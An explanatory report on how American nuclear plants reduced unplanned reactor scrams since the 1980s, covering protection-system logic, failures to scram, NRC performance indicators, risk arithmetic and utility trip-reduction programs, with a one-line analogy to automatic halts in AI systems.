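# How nuclear power plants cut unplanned scrams while keeping shutdown protection

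## What a scram is and how shutdown systems fail

A scram, or reactor trip, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor by inserting its control rods. Either an automatic system or an operator can start one. In the United States, automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to about one per reactor every two years from 1997 on, according to *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a 2003 review by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. Owners had a financial reason to reduce scrams, since a reactor that has shut down sells no electricity. The way they did it matters more for safety, because a plant can have fewer scrams either because less goes wrong or because its protection has become harder to trigger. A count of scrams can't distinguish between the two. Designers of automatic halts for AI systems face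 the same ambiguity when they try to eliminate false halts.

### The chain reaction and the heat that outlasts it

American power reactors run on uranium that contains a few percent uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei. The rest leak out of the core or are absorbed without causing a split. When each split leads on average to exactly one more, the reaction sustains itself at constant power, which is how a plant normally runs.

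A control rod is a concentrated neutron absorber. Pushing it into the core leaves fewer neutrons for the fuel, so power falls. A scram stops the chain reaction by inserting the rods, which takes two to four seconds according to *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a chapter of the NRC's training manual.

Both American reactor types use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons, since uranium-235 absorbs slow neutrons more readily. In a pressurized-water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. That water passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor (BWR), the water boils in the core and the steam goes directly to the turbine. PWR control rods hang above the core and fall in when their drives lose power, while BWR control rods enter from below, so hydraulic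 equipment has to push them up.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a scram because the fragments of split uranium are radioactive. Their decay gives off a few percent of full power in the first minutes and less as the hours pass. Control rods have no effect on this decay heat, so water has to keep flowing past the fuel long after the shutdown. The metal tubes that hold the fuel can be damaged above 1,800°F, and the threshold for significant fuel damage in the NRC manual is a sustained temperature above 2,200°F.

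After a scram, decay heat normally leaves by much the same route as heat does during operation. Steam bypasses the turbine and condenses in the main condenser, and the feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators (in a PWR) or the reactor vessel (in a BWR). If that route fails, the plant depends on backup equipment.

### One signal, from sensor to rods

NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* describes how high pressure triggers a scram in a common PWR design. Normal pressure in the reactor's water is 2,235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), according to NRC training material. If a fault cuts the feedwater, heat builds up and the pressure rises. Relief valves should open early enough to keep the pressure below the level that triggers a scram. If it keeps rising anyway, four sensors detect the rise. Each sensor feeds a separate chain of electronics,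 called a channel, with its own power supply. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a setpoint, here 2,385 psig. When the reading reaches the setpoint, the switch turns off and its output drops to zero, which counts as one vote for a scram.

Every channel feeds two identical sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. When a channel's bistable loses its output, a relay in each train opens a contact. This trip requires two of the four channels, so one open contact does not trip the reactor. When a second channel also reaches the setpoint, each train cuts the current to a coil that holds its reactor trip breaker closed. The breaker is a large switch in the line that powers the rod drives. The two breakers are in series, so if either opens, every drive loses power and the rods fall.

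The whole chain triggers a scram by losing power, so a dead power supply pushes the system toward a scram. The manual describes loss of input power as the system's most likely mode of failure. The voting rule keeps a single sensor stuck high from scramming the reactor, and it still lets the other three sensors trigger a scram if one is stuck low.

Two kinds of failure get past these defences. One keeps the current on. NRC's *IN 85-18* (1985) warned plants of short circuits in the circuit boards that feed the breaker coils in this Westinghouse design. Each train has one such board, so losing one removes the redundancy of the automatic trip. The other kind is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts, so adding channels gives only limited protection. If both boards fail, the automatic scram fails, though an operator can still scram the reactor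 by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, which covers 1984 to 1995, attributed about 95 percent of the estimated chance of failure to common causes.

### Spurious trips, avoidable scrams and failures to scram

A spurious trip is a scram that happens when no measured quantity has actually passed its limit. Routine testing makes spurious trips more likely. Technicians test the channels one at a time while the reactor runs. For most channels, they first switch the output to its tripped state, which counts as one vote to scram. The two-out-of-four rule then becomes one out of three, so if a sensor in another channel fails high, the reactor scrams even at normal pressure.

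Some of the neutron detectors that operators rely on at low power trip the reactor even more easily. They use one-out-of-two logic, so putting either channel into test would scram the reactor. To prevent this, technicians first bypass the channel, taking it temporarily out of service. If they forget, the test causes a spurious trip. The bypass leaves only one channel monitoring the reactor, which reduces protection until the test ends.

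An avoidable scram is a correct response to a fault that better equipment, maintenance or work practice would have prevented. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with one. While a maintenance crew was working on the resin that cleans the plant's water, a little water got into the compressed-air lines that operate instruments and valves. The feedwater pumps stopped, then the turbine, and pressure rose until the reactor scrammed. The scram was correct, but keeping water out of the air lines would have made it unnecessary.

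A failure to scram happens when the reactor needs to shut down but the control rods do not go in. On June 28, 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a BWR in Alabama, were shutting down to repair the feedwater system. At about 30 percent power they scrammed the reactor by hand, as their procedure required. According to NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 rods did not go all the way in, all of them on the east side of the core. Lochbaum (2012) writes in *Fission Stories #107* that many had hardly moved. A second scram left 59 rods partly out and a third left 47. The fourth put the rest in, about 15 minutes after the first attempt.

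Investigators suspected that water left in the scram discharge volume caused the failure. This piping receives the water that the rod drives push out as they move, and if it is already full, the water has nowhere to go. The operators had been draining it between attempts, which fits the gradual improvement. No voting rule could have helped, because the fault lay outside the sensors and logic. The timing was lucky, since the shutdown was routine, power was already low, and coolant flow, temperature and pressure stayed normal.

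Regulators worry most about a failure to scram during a real disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, which they call an anticipated transient without scram (ATWS). In a PWR that has lost its feedwater, the steam generators can boil dry in less than two minutes, after which the pressure rises sharply. The NRC review treats anything above 3,200 psig as unacceptable, partly because the pressure might disable valves needed to inject water containing boron, another neutron absorber. In a BWR, the excess steam heats a large pool of water in the containment. In 1983 the agency estimated that operators would have about 2 minutes to start injecting boron in the more severe case and about 17 in the milder one. Three years after Browns Ferry, the trip breakers failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey, and the agency adopted a rule on ATWS in 1984.

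### Why a needless scram costs safety

At Three Mile Island, the control rods went in but the cooling failed. Workers had mistakenly left valves closed after maintenance two days earlier, which blocked the emergency feedwater at first. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Because cooling can fail even after the rods go in, engineers class a scram as an initiating event, a disturbance after which safety equipment must work to keep the core cooled. The danger is greater when the plant also loses its normal means of removing heat, so NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) rates such shutdowns as more significant for risk than uncomplicated ones. A spurious trip introduces these risks at a plant that had nothing wrong with it.

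So the yearly risk has two parts:

- Cooling risk = scrams per year × chance that cooling then fails
- Failure-to-scram risk = real demands per year × chance that the rods do not go in × chance that the backups fail to cope

The backups are equipment and operator actions such as boron injection. This example uses round numbers for illustration only. It assumes that three of every four scrams respond to real faults and one is spurious. It also assumes that cooling fails badly enough to damage the core after 1 scram in 100,000, that the rods fail in 2 of every 100,000 demands, and that the backups fail 1 time in 10. The rod figure is close to the 2.2 per 100,000 that Idaho National Laboratory estimated for a Westinghouse system without help from operators. The table gives the results as core damage events per million years of reactor operation.

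| Illustrative case | Scrams per year | Real demands per year | Rods fail, per 100,000 demands | Cooling risk | Failure-to-scram risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four scrams a year | 4 | 3 | 2 | 40 | 6 | 46 |
| One scram every two years, through fewer faults and test errors | 0.5 | 0.375 | 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| Spurious trips gone, through a less sensitive system | 3 | 3 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |

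Reducing scrams from four a year to one every two years cuts both risks by a factor of eight, and most of the benefit comes from the lower cooling risk. On these numbers, avoiding one spurious trip per year prevents 10 events per million years, even with no change to the protection system.

In the last case, the plant eliminates its spurious trips by making the system slower to react, perhaps with a higher setpoint or a longer delay. It still has three real faults a year. If the change makes the rods ten times as likely to stay out when needed, the total risk roughly doubles. A tenfold increase is pessimistic for a modest setpoint change, but the resulting failure rate, 2 in 10,000 demands, is the NRC's estimate for Westinghouse plants after the Salem failures.

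How much less reliable the rods can become before the gain is lost depends heavily on the backups. If the backups fail 1 time in 10, the chance of the rods failing could rise to about 2.7 times its starting value before the plant was worse off. The agency's figures for backup failure range from about 1 in 20 at Westinghouse plants to about 1 in 2 at plants built by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. At 1 in 20, the chance of the rods failing could more than quadruple before the gain disappeared, while at 1 in 2, an increase of a third would cancel it.

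### Fewer faults or less sensitivity

Fixing the faults that require a scram lowers both risks. A plant whose feedwater pumps rarely fail has fewer scrams and less often badly needs the rods to go in. Better testing practice lowers only the cooling risk because it removes spurious trips, in which nothing is wrong and the plant would simply keep running if the rods stayed out.

Making the shutdown system less sensitive reduces the number of scrams without fixing the underlying faults, and it may raise the chance that a needed scram comes late or never. That risk depends on the trip. Some trips respond to an early sign of trouble, such as a turbine stop, well before the reactor approaches its limits. A plant that can handle the disturbance without a scram may lose little protection by removing one of these trips.

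The protection system's small share of total risk can make such changes look safer than they are. The NRC manual attributes 6.3 percent of core damage risk at the Surry plant in Virginia to protection-system failure, and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah in Tennessee. The shares are low because the system almost always works. If it were certain to fail, the estimated core damage frequency would be about 1,300 times higher at Surry and 450 times higher at Sequoyah.

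When the Commission issued its ATWS rule in 1984, it also urged plants to reduce the number of challenges to their safety systems and to set up programs to keep the trip system reliable. By the arithmetic above, this is sound advice, since the first measure reduces the number of demands and the second reduces the chance of failure. The NRC's 2003 review credited the drop in scrams with cutting the ATWS risk by a factor of eight, and concluded that this drop had probably reduced the risk more than the backup equipment the rule required.

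That calculation has a weakness, though. The reviewers used the rate of automatic scrams to measure how often a reactor needed one, so a plant that had merely become less sensitive would have earned the same credit as a plant with fewer faults. They also left out scrams started by operators, which had become a larger fraction of the total, and acknowledged that including them would roughly double the rate.

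## How scrams are counted and how far they fell

How far scrams fell at American plants depends partly on which scrams are counted. The rate in the NRC's 2003 review covers only automatic scrams. Since 2000 the agency has also tracked a broader unplanned scrams indicator, which includes scrams that operators start by hand.

### The formula

Every quarter, the owner of each reactor reports two numbers to the NRC. One is how many unplanned scrams happened while the reactor was critical, meaning that its chain reaction was sustaining itself. The other is how many hours it was critical. The agency adds up the last four quarters and calculates:

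- Unplanned scrams indicator = unplanned scrams × 7,000 ÷ critical hours

A reactor that runs about 80 percent of the time is critical for roughly 7,000 hours a year, so the indicator approximates the number of scrams in a year of operation. Its limits are 3.0, 6.0 and 25.0. A reactor that ran for all 8,760 hours of a year would score 2.4 with three scrams and 3.2 with four, so it would exceed the first limit on the fourth scram. A reactor that ran for less than about 6,900 hours would exceed that limit with three scrams.

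Dividing by critical hours gives odd results for a reactor that has barely run. One scram in 1,000 hours gives 7.0, which is past the second limit, while seven scrams in a full year give only 5.6. The counting rules are in the *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), which the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, developed with NRC staff. Under these rules, a reactor with fewer than 2,400 critical hours in the last four quarters gets no indicator value, though its owner still reports the scrams and the hours. The stated reason is that a small denominator can make a rate misleadingly high. The cutoff also prevents a reactor from crossing the first limit on a single scram, because one scram in 2,400 hours gives 2.9.

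The guideline gives the example of a made-up reactor that has three scrams in four quarters and scores 2.4. It then has two scrams in each of the next two quarters, and its indicator rises to 4.1 and then 5.1. Because each value covers a year, a bad quarter affects the indicator for three more quarters.

Owners must count scrams from equipment failures, human error and spurious signals, as well as scrams that operators start because an abnormal or emergency procedure requires them. The NRC kept these manual scrams in the count over objections from some in the industry. Owners leave out scrams that are part of planned tests, scrams that finish a planned shutdown at 35 percent power or less under normal procedures, and shutdowns ahead of a tornado or a range fire that threatens the power lines. A runback, which is a fast automatic cut in power without a full scram, does not count unless it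 leads to one. A plant that responds to a fault with a runback instead of a scram therefore improves its indicator.

### Where the limits come from

The first limit separates unusual plants from normal ones. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the staff took the highest value each plant had recorded and chose a round number that about 95 percent of plants stayed under. They rejected the average plus two standard deviations because a few very bad plants would have raised the limit.

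The other two limits come from core damage calculations. Analysts raised the scram rate in computer models of existing plants to see how much the estimated core damage frequency rose. They used seven simplified NRC models and six models from plant owners, along with results from twelve more owners' models.

| Limit | Scrams needed in a full year | Basis | What crossing it means |
|---|---|---|---|
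| 3.0 | 4 | About 95 percent of plants stayed below it | The NRC may increase its oversight |
| 6.0 | 8 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 100,000 per year | The NRC takes specific action |
| 25.0 | 32 | Core damage frequency rises by 1 in 10,000 per year | Unacceptable loss of safety margin |

These limits give a rough idea of the risk from one scram. If a normal plant has about one scram a year, a plant at 6.0 has five extra and a plant at 25.0 has 24 extra. Dividing the added risk by the extra scrams gives a 2 to 4 in a million chance of core damage per scram. This estimate is accurate only to an order of magnitude, since the NRC notes that the risk behind a given value varies considerably between plants.

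At 3 per million, it is still well below the 10 per million in the earlier illustration, so eliminating one spurious trip a year reduces risk less, and a smaller loss of shutdown reliability cancels the gain. If the backups fail 1 time in 10, the plant is worse off once the chance of the rods failing exceeds about 1.5 times its starting value, compared with 2.7 times at 10 per million.

### The American record since 1980

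No series covers the early 1980s to the present under one definition. The earliest figure, a median of 7.3 automatic scrams per plant in 1980, comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). A median of whole numbers can't be 7.3, so this is presumably a rate per 7,000 critical hours. Plants ran much less then, so the typical plant probably had closer to six scrams that year.

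The NRC's *Trips of U.S. Power Reactors in 1983* counted 499 unplanned trips at 77 plants, or 6.5 per plant, whereas the 2003 review gives about four automatic scrams per reactor for that year. The NRC count probably includes events that the review leaves out. Heltemes's *Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips*, a similar NRC analysis of 1984, counted every time the protection system acted and control rods moved, which could include trips at a reactor that was not yet critical.

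The trade group's 2020 report lists the number of unplanned trips nationwide for each year from 1988. The number fell from 285 in 1988 to 157 in 1995 and 90 in 1997. The decline was then slower and less even, with 113 trips in 2003, 77 in 2010 and 44 in 2018. About four-fifths of the drop between 1988 and 2018 had happened by 1997.

Trips kept falling after two publications raised the possibility that progress was ending. The NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, with data through June 1989, suggested that the general improvement might be leveling off, but trips fell by almost two-thirds over the next eight years. In 2000 a trade magazine asked whether the world's plants had reached the limit of improvement, and the number of trips at American plants has halved since then.

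The NRC published rates for automatic scrams alone by fiscal year. In its *Fiscal Year 2007 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, the rate starts at 0.48 per reactor in 1998 and peaks at 0.75 in 2003. *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* extends the series to 2008, when the rate was 0.29. Dean (2016), in *Fiscal Year 2015 Results of the Industry Trends Program*, reported both measures for 2006 to 2015, so they can be compared directly.

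NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a trade site's tally of reports to the NRC, shows an average of 41 scrams a year over the last five full years and 19 so far in 2026. Its peak, 69 in 2013, matches the trade group's figure for that year. Nuclear Engineering International reported 95 reactors under NRC oversight in 2025, including one that had not yet restarted, so the recent rate is about 0.43 scrams per reactor per year.

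The table converts the yearly trip counts for 1988, 1997 and 2018 into rates by assuming a round 100 reactors.

| Period | What the figure covers | Scrams per reactor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | All unplanned trips, broad definition | 6.5 | NRC |
| 1983 | Automatic scrams | About 4 | NRC's 2003 review |
| 1988 | Unplanned trips | About 2.9 | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| 1997 | Unplanned trips | About 0.9 | Nuclear Energy Institute |
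| 1998–2005 | Automatic scrams | 0.55 | NRC |
| 2006–2015 | Automatic scrams | 0.38 | Dean |
| 2006–2015 | Automatic and manual scrams | About 0.65 (0.57 per 7,000 critical hours) | Dean |
| 2018 | Unplanned trips | About 0.4 | Nuclear Energy Institute |
| 2021–2025 | Automatic and manual scrams | About 0.43 | NukeWorker |

The drop from the first row to the last is fifteenfold, but this probably overstates the decline because the 1983 definition was broader. Automatic scrams, which are counted on the same basis in both periods, fell about tenfold between 1983 and 2006–2015.

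Even recent counts don't agree exactly. For the NRC's public dashboard, described in *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, agency staff read each event report and judge whether the reactor was critical, whether the shutdown was planned and whether something had gone wrong. Their total can differ from the one that owners report for the indicator. Idaho National Laboratory's studies of trips since 1988 include an unplanned trip only if the reactor was critical and already producing enough power to heat its water.

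### What sets off a scram

*Analysis of reactor trips involving balance-of-plant failures*, a Mitre Corporation study of 1984 and 1985, attributed most trips to the balance of plant. This is the equipment, such as feedwater pumps and turbines, that turns the reactor's heat into electricity. Heltemes concluded from the 1984 trips that fewer hardware failures, mainly in the same equipment, would mean fewer trips.

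For later years, Dean sorted events by what the plant lost. The table averages his yearly rates for 2006 to 2015.

| Event | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| General transient (none of the specific losses below) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Loss of the condenser as a place to send heat | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Loss of main feedwater (both types together) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Loss of outside electric power (both types together) | 0.03 | 0.03 |

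*Events per year of critical operation*

General transients made up roughly five out of six of the events. Several more dangerous kinds, including a ruptured steam generator tube, did not happen in those ten years. These categories describe the state of the plant after the fault rather than the cause of the fault, so they can't show how many scrams came from worn parts and how many from mistakes.

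Complicated scrams, in which operators face added difficulties after the rods go in, occurred roughly 6 to 15 times a year nationwide from 2006 to 2015. Neither complicated scrams nor unplanned scrams overall had a statistically significant trend over that decade, so the early gains did not continue.

Of the 779 scrams that NukeWorker has logged since January 2011, the protection system started 464 and operators started 315, so a rate that counts only automatic scrams leaves out about two in five. Dean's two series for 2006 to 2015 imply nearly the same split. The automatic-only rate would also fall if operators more often scrammed the reactor before the protection system did, even if the number of faults stayed the same.

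About 62 percent of the logged scrams happened at 90 percent power or more, where reactors spend most of their time. Over the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power after a scram.

### The rest of the world

*Trends & Patterns Rept of Unplanned Reactor Trips at US LWRs*, a summary the NRC released in 2024, reports that American plants had higher average trip rates in 1984 than plants in the other countries the NRC examined. This was early evidence that reactors could run safely with fewer trips than American plants had, although the foreign plants had different designs and may have had different trip settings.

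The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) collects performance figures from plants in many countries. *A limit to improvement* (Nuclear Engineering International, 2000) reported that WANO's world rate of automatic scrams was leveling off after several years of improvement. In 2019 the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's safety organization, told the Senate that the United States had the highest-performing nuclear industry in the world by WANO standards. He based this on an index of twelve measures, including scrams and industrial accidents, so a country can lead the index without having the fewest scrams.

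WANO calculates each plant's automatic scrams per 7,000 critical hours, then averages the rates across plants. By this measure, the American rate for 2006 to 2015 was about 0.34. At rates this low, the median is less informative than the average, because it can't improve once more than half the plants have a year without an automatic scram. The American median was zero every year from 1998 to 2000, even though the average plant still had about one automatic scram every two years.

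### How little one year reveals

If a plant's scrams happen independently at a constant average rate of λ per year, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly *k* scrams in a year as e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. The table shows these chances for a typical plant, which averages one scram every two years, and for plants with underlying rates two and four times higher.

| Scrams in one year | Average of 0.5 a year | Average of 1 a year | Average of 2 a year |
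|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1 | 30% | 37% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 6% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 0.2% | 1.9% | 14% |

A plant with four times the typical scram rate still has about a one in seven chance of going a year without a scram. If it runs all year, it needs at least four scrams to exceed the first limit, and the chance of that is also only about one in seven. A typical plant therefore rarely exceeds the limit by chance, but a plant that is much worse than average also stays within it in most years.

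Two scrams in one year are weak evidence that a plant has a high underlying scram rate. If one plant in ten has a rate of 2 a year and the rest have 0.5, a plant with two scrams in a year still has about a 72 percent chance of being one of the ordinary plants. A year with no scrams is also weak evidence of a low rate. At the usual 95 percent level, it rules out only underlying rates above about 3 a year. A plant would need six years in a row without a scram to show that its rate was below 0.5.

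The first limit has also become easier to meet as plants have improved. The staff set it using performance in 1997 and 1998, when roughly the worst 5 percent of plants exceeded 3.0. By the last quarter of 2019, every performance indicator at every American plant was within its first limit. The table would lead us to expect this, given that most plants have less than one scram a year.

Combining all the plants makes it much easier to tell a real change from chance. At about 41 scrams a year, chance alone typically moves the national total up or down by about six. Dean's automatic scram rates for 2006 to 2015 varied between 0.29 and 0.48, almost exactly the spread a constant rate would produce. The drop from an average of 63 scrams a year in 2011–2015 to 41 in the last five years is much too large to be chance, and reactor closures explain only a small part of it.

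Long records can also show differences between individual plants. One reactor has had 29 scrams since 2011, while the average for the 103 reactors in the log is between seven and eight, a gap that luck can't plausibly explain. A reactor would need 32 scrams in a single full year to cross the 25.0 limit, which is more than this one has had in the whole period.

Travers (2001), in *Development of an Industry Trends Program for Operating Power Reactors*, described an NRC plan for national monitoring that took the same problem into account by looking for trends only in at least four years of data. He also warned against reading too much into a statistically significant trend. A rise in automatic scrams from 0.4 to 0.7 per plant over several years could be significant and still add little risk, and total risk might even fall if more dangerous events became rarer.

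The Poisson calculation assumes that scrams are independent, which is not always true. The blackout of August 2003 cut outside power to eight operating reactors at once. The eight resulting scrams would account for about 0.08 of that year's automatic scram rate of 0.75. When the NRC calculated how much variation to expect in its power-loss statistics, it treated the eight losses as a single event.

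### What the count leaves out

The indicator measures how often reactors scram, so a failure to scram can go unrecorded. The first attempt to scram Browns Ferry in 1980 left 76 rods partly out, but it would probably not count under the present rules. It came at about 30 percent power during a planned shutdown, and the rules have an exclusion for scrams at 35 percent or less. At higher power, an unplanned shutdown in which the rods stuck and operators used boron instead would count as one scram, the same as a routine one.

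Scram totals alone also can't show how much of the decline came from better equipment and how much from less sensitive protection. Better equipment plausibly explains much of it, since most trips in the mid-1980s started outside the reactor.

A clean record of actual scrams also can't settle whether shutdown still works. Even if the rods had gone in properly in all 779 scrams since 2011, that would rule out only a failure rate above about 1 in 260. The estimated failure rate for the Westinghouse system was about 2 in 100,000, nearly 200 times lower.

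Cutting scrams makes this kind of evidence even scarcer. If shutdown systems became ten times less reliable than the Westinghouse estimate, they would fail about once every 18 years on average at the 1988 rate of 285 scrams a year, and about once every 120 years at 41 scrams a year.

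## Industry programs to cut scrams, and their results

In the second half of the 1980s, when scrams were falling quickly, American utilities were running programs to reduce them. Companies that owned the same make of reactor pooled their records, looked for the fault behind each scram and recommended fixes. The timing suggests that the programs worked, but several other changes at the plants in those years could also have reduced scrams.

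### The 1985 commitment

In March 1984 the utilities formed a joint committee that later became the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC). According to *Road to excellence through industry self-management*, an account by people involved, the utilities wanted to make federal rules on management and staffing unnecessary. In 1985 the council began an initiative that committed every nuclear utility to policies and practices for reducing unplanned scrams.

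The council set its first numerical goal in 1984 and lowered it every year, according to *Analysis of Reactor Trips Originating in Balance of Plant Systems* (Stetson, Gallagher and colleagues, 1990), a study for the NRC. The council left the methods to the owners' groups and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's target for 1990 was 1.5 automatic scrams per reactor per year. At a 1986 symposium in Tokyo, the head of the NRC's reactor regulation office had recommended a similar limit of two a year by 1990.

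In *Component Failures That Lead to Reactor Scrams* (1980), Burns, Wilson and Lim ranked the causes of scrams at 35 reactors, but their records usually identified only the part that failed. They warned that only a detailed investigation of each scram could uncover the basic causes. Records improved in 1984, when plants began to file newly required scram reports. *Scram reduction as a means of availability improvement* describes how engineers at Stone & Webster, a plant designer, searched that year's reports for feedwater and condensate faults that changes in design or procedure could correct.

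INPO's analysts found that plants of similar design and age had very different scram rates, which meant that some plants had already solved problems that others still had. INPO teams visited plants with few scrams and compiled more than 100 design changes and working techniques, according to *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 conference paper. The differences between plants could be large. Stetson and colleagues counted 34 balance-of-plant trips at Salem 2 from 1984 to 1988 and one at Prairie Island 2, both Westinghouse reactors.

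### Three owners' groups

The Westinghouse owners started their Trip Reduction and Assessment Program in June 1985. They reviewed operating records from 1979 to 1985 and traced about 40 percent of automatic trips, the largest share, to the feedwater system, according to *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors*. The program concentrated on feedwater control at low power and on the trip that scrams the reactor when a steam generator runs low on water. Several plants modified both the controls and that trip, so part of the Westinghouse improvement may reflect a more lenient trip. *Westinghouse owner's group trip reduction accomplishments* lists economics alongside reliability and safety as motives for the program.

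Owners of General Electric boiling water reactors (BWRs) set up a Scram Frequency Reduction Committee. At first it mainly held meetings where utilities exchanged operating experience. In 1986 it added studies of system design and workshops on maintenance, according to *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*. The committee also built a database of automatic and manual scrams and their causes, and asked why some BWRs kept running after a component failure that scrammed others.

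Babcock & Wilcox plants averaged 4.5 trips each in 1985, compared with an industry average of 4.3, according to the *Babcock and Wilcox Owners' Group program*, the group's own 1989 account. In early 1986 the owners set goals to reduce trips and make the plant response after each one smoother. They investigated every trip, reviewed the systems that caused trips and kept a list of recommendations.

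According to the B&W Owners Group's *Recommendation Tracking System Report* (1988), a technical committee voted on each proposal, and a steering committee decided whether to add it to the list. Each utility then evaluated the recommendation for its own plant and reported whether it had adopted it. A utility could reject a recommendation that wouldn't solve the problem, wouldn't improve the plant overall or would cost too much for the benefit, but it had to explain why. The group marked the most valuable recommendations as "key" so that utilities would deal with them first.

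Many key recommendations concerned the integrated control system, which coordinates the reactor, feedwater and turbine. They included preventing the system from losing power and improving its ability to carry out a runback. The group also recommended making the protection less sensitive by raising the setpoint for the high-pressure trip and the power level above which a turbine stop would scram the reactor.

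To measure the results, Stetson and colleagues reviewed 2,030 event reports. They identified 1,405 trips from 1984 to 1988 that began in the balance of plant, which produced about two-thirds of all trips. They followed the same 76 reactors throughout, all licensed before 1983, so that new plants wouldn't distort the trend. The table includes Combustion Engineering reactors, whose owners had a separate program.

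| Reactor supplier | Reactors | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 33 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| General Electric | 26 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 8 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Combustion Engineering | 9 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| All | 76 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

*Balance-of-plant trips per reactor per year of critical operation*

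The Westinghouse rate fell by 53 percent, the most of the four, and Stetson and colleagues thought the owners' program was probably the reason. The General Electric rate fell by 39 percent, mostly in 1988.

The Babcock & Wilcox figures are harder to interpret. The owners' claim that their trip rate had stayed below the industry average since 1986 fits the table. However, 1985 was an exceptionally bad year for these plants, and their 1986 rate was the same as in 1984. A program that began in early 1986 would have been followed by a large improvement even if the plants had only returned to normal. Rancho Seco in California, which had the worst record in the group, did not run between late 1985 and early 1988. From 1984 to 1988 the group's rate fell by 28 percent, the smallest drop among the four groups.

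Avoiding trips reduced risk much more at some plants than at others. Stetson and colleagues took six risk studies of five plants and replaced the trip rates with rates from the ten best and ten worst performers. The best plants averaged 0.9 balance-of-plant trips a year and the worst 4.85. For BWRs, the worst rates gave an estimated core melt frequency two to four times as high as the best rates gave. For PWRs the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3. The figures for Connecticut Yankee, a PWR, imply about 17 core melts per million ordinary trips, several times the 2 to 4 per million on which the NRC based its later limits.

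### Tracing each scram to its cause

Investigators begin a root-cause analysis by working out which component failed first and how the plant responded. They then ask why the component failed and why nobody caught it earlier. Each answer needs its own fix. The last step is to check whether other plants have the same weakness. The Babcock & Wilcox owners included this exchange of information between plants in their program, along with peer reviews.

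Investigators who stop at the first cause of a trip often miss another. Stetson and colleagues judged that 30 percent of the trips needed at least two causes. In one of their examples, a test trips the plant because another channel had already failed unnoticed. If the investigators blame only the test, the plant still has no way to notice the next failed channel. Most of the trips with several causes involved an existing weakness that was exposed when related equipment operated. Coincidental and common-cause failures were less typical.

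### Steadier feedwater control

Feedwater problems caused 40 percent of the 1,405 trips, and about three-fifths of those came from the control equipment. In a PWR, the controls adjust a valve to keep the water level in each steam generator steady, and the reactor scrams if the level falls too far.

Steam generator water level is hardest to control at low power. Adding cool water collapses some of the steam bubbles in the steam generator, so the level drops at first even though there is more water. If a controller or operator responds to that drop by adding more water, the level later overshoots. Plants spend little time at low power, yet 28 percent of the balance-of-plant trips happened at or below 25 percent power, mostly because of feedwater problems.

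An older control system may have one set of electronics for each valve, so a single failed circuit card can move the valve and scram the reactor. A redundant system has a second controller that takes over when the first fails. Digital controls can also compare several sensors, ignore a reading that disagrees with the others, and adjust their response at low power. Florida Power & Light installed digital feedwater controls at its St. Lucie plant and, by its own assessment, had excellent results at low power.

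Pump type also seemed to matter. Plants with motor-driven feedwater pumps averaged 3.2 balance-of-plant trips per critical year, while plants with turbine-driven pumps averaged 5.5. Spare pumping capacity helped much less. Plants that could supply full flow with one pump out of service averaged 3.8 trips, compared with 4.4 for plants with little or no spare capacity. One likely reason is that an extra pump doesn't help when the controls are at fault. Plants with motor-driven pumps may have differed from the others in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that those pumps prevent trips.

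### Single components that can trip the plant

Designers often built the balance of plant without redundancy because it was not safety equipment. One failed valve, relay or power supply could stop the turbine or cut off feedwater, and the reactor would scram. Engineers find these components by working out what would happen if each part of each system failed in every plausible way, including by sending a false signal.

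The best remedy is to keep a component failure from causing a scram. A plant can add a second component, as long as the two don't share a power supply or another weak point. It can also program the controls to reject an impossible reading, as the B&W Owners Group recommended for coolant temperature and steam pressure. When it loses one feedwater pump, it can automatically reduce reactor power (a runback) so that the remaining pump can keep up. The reactor's own trips stay in place if the runback fails.

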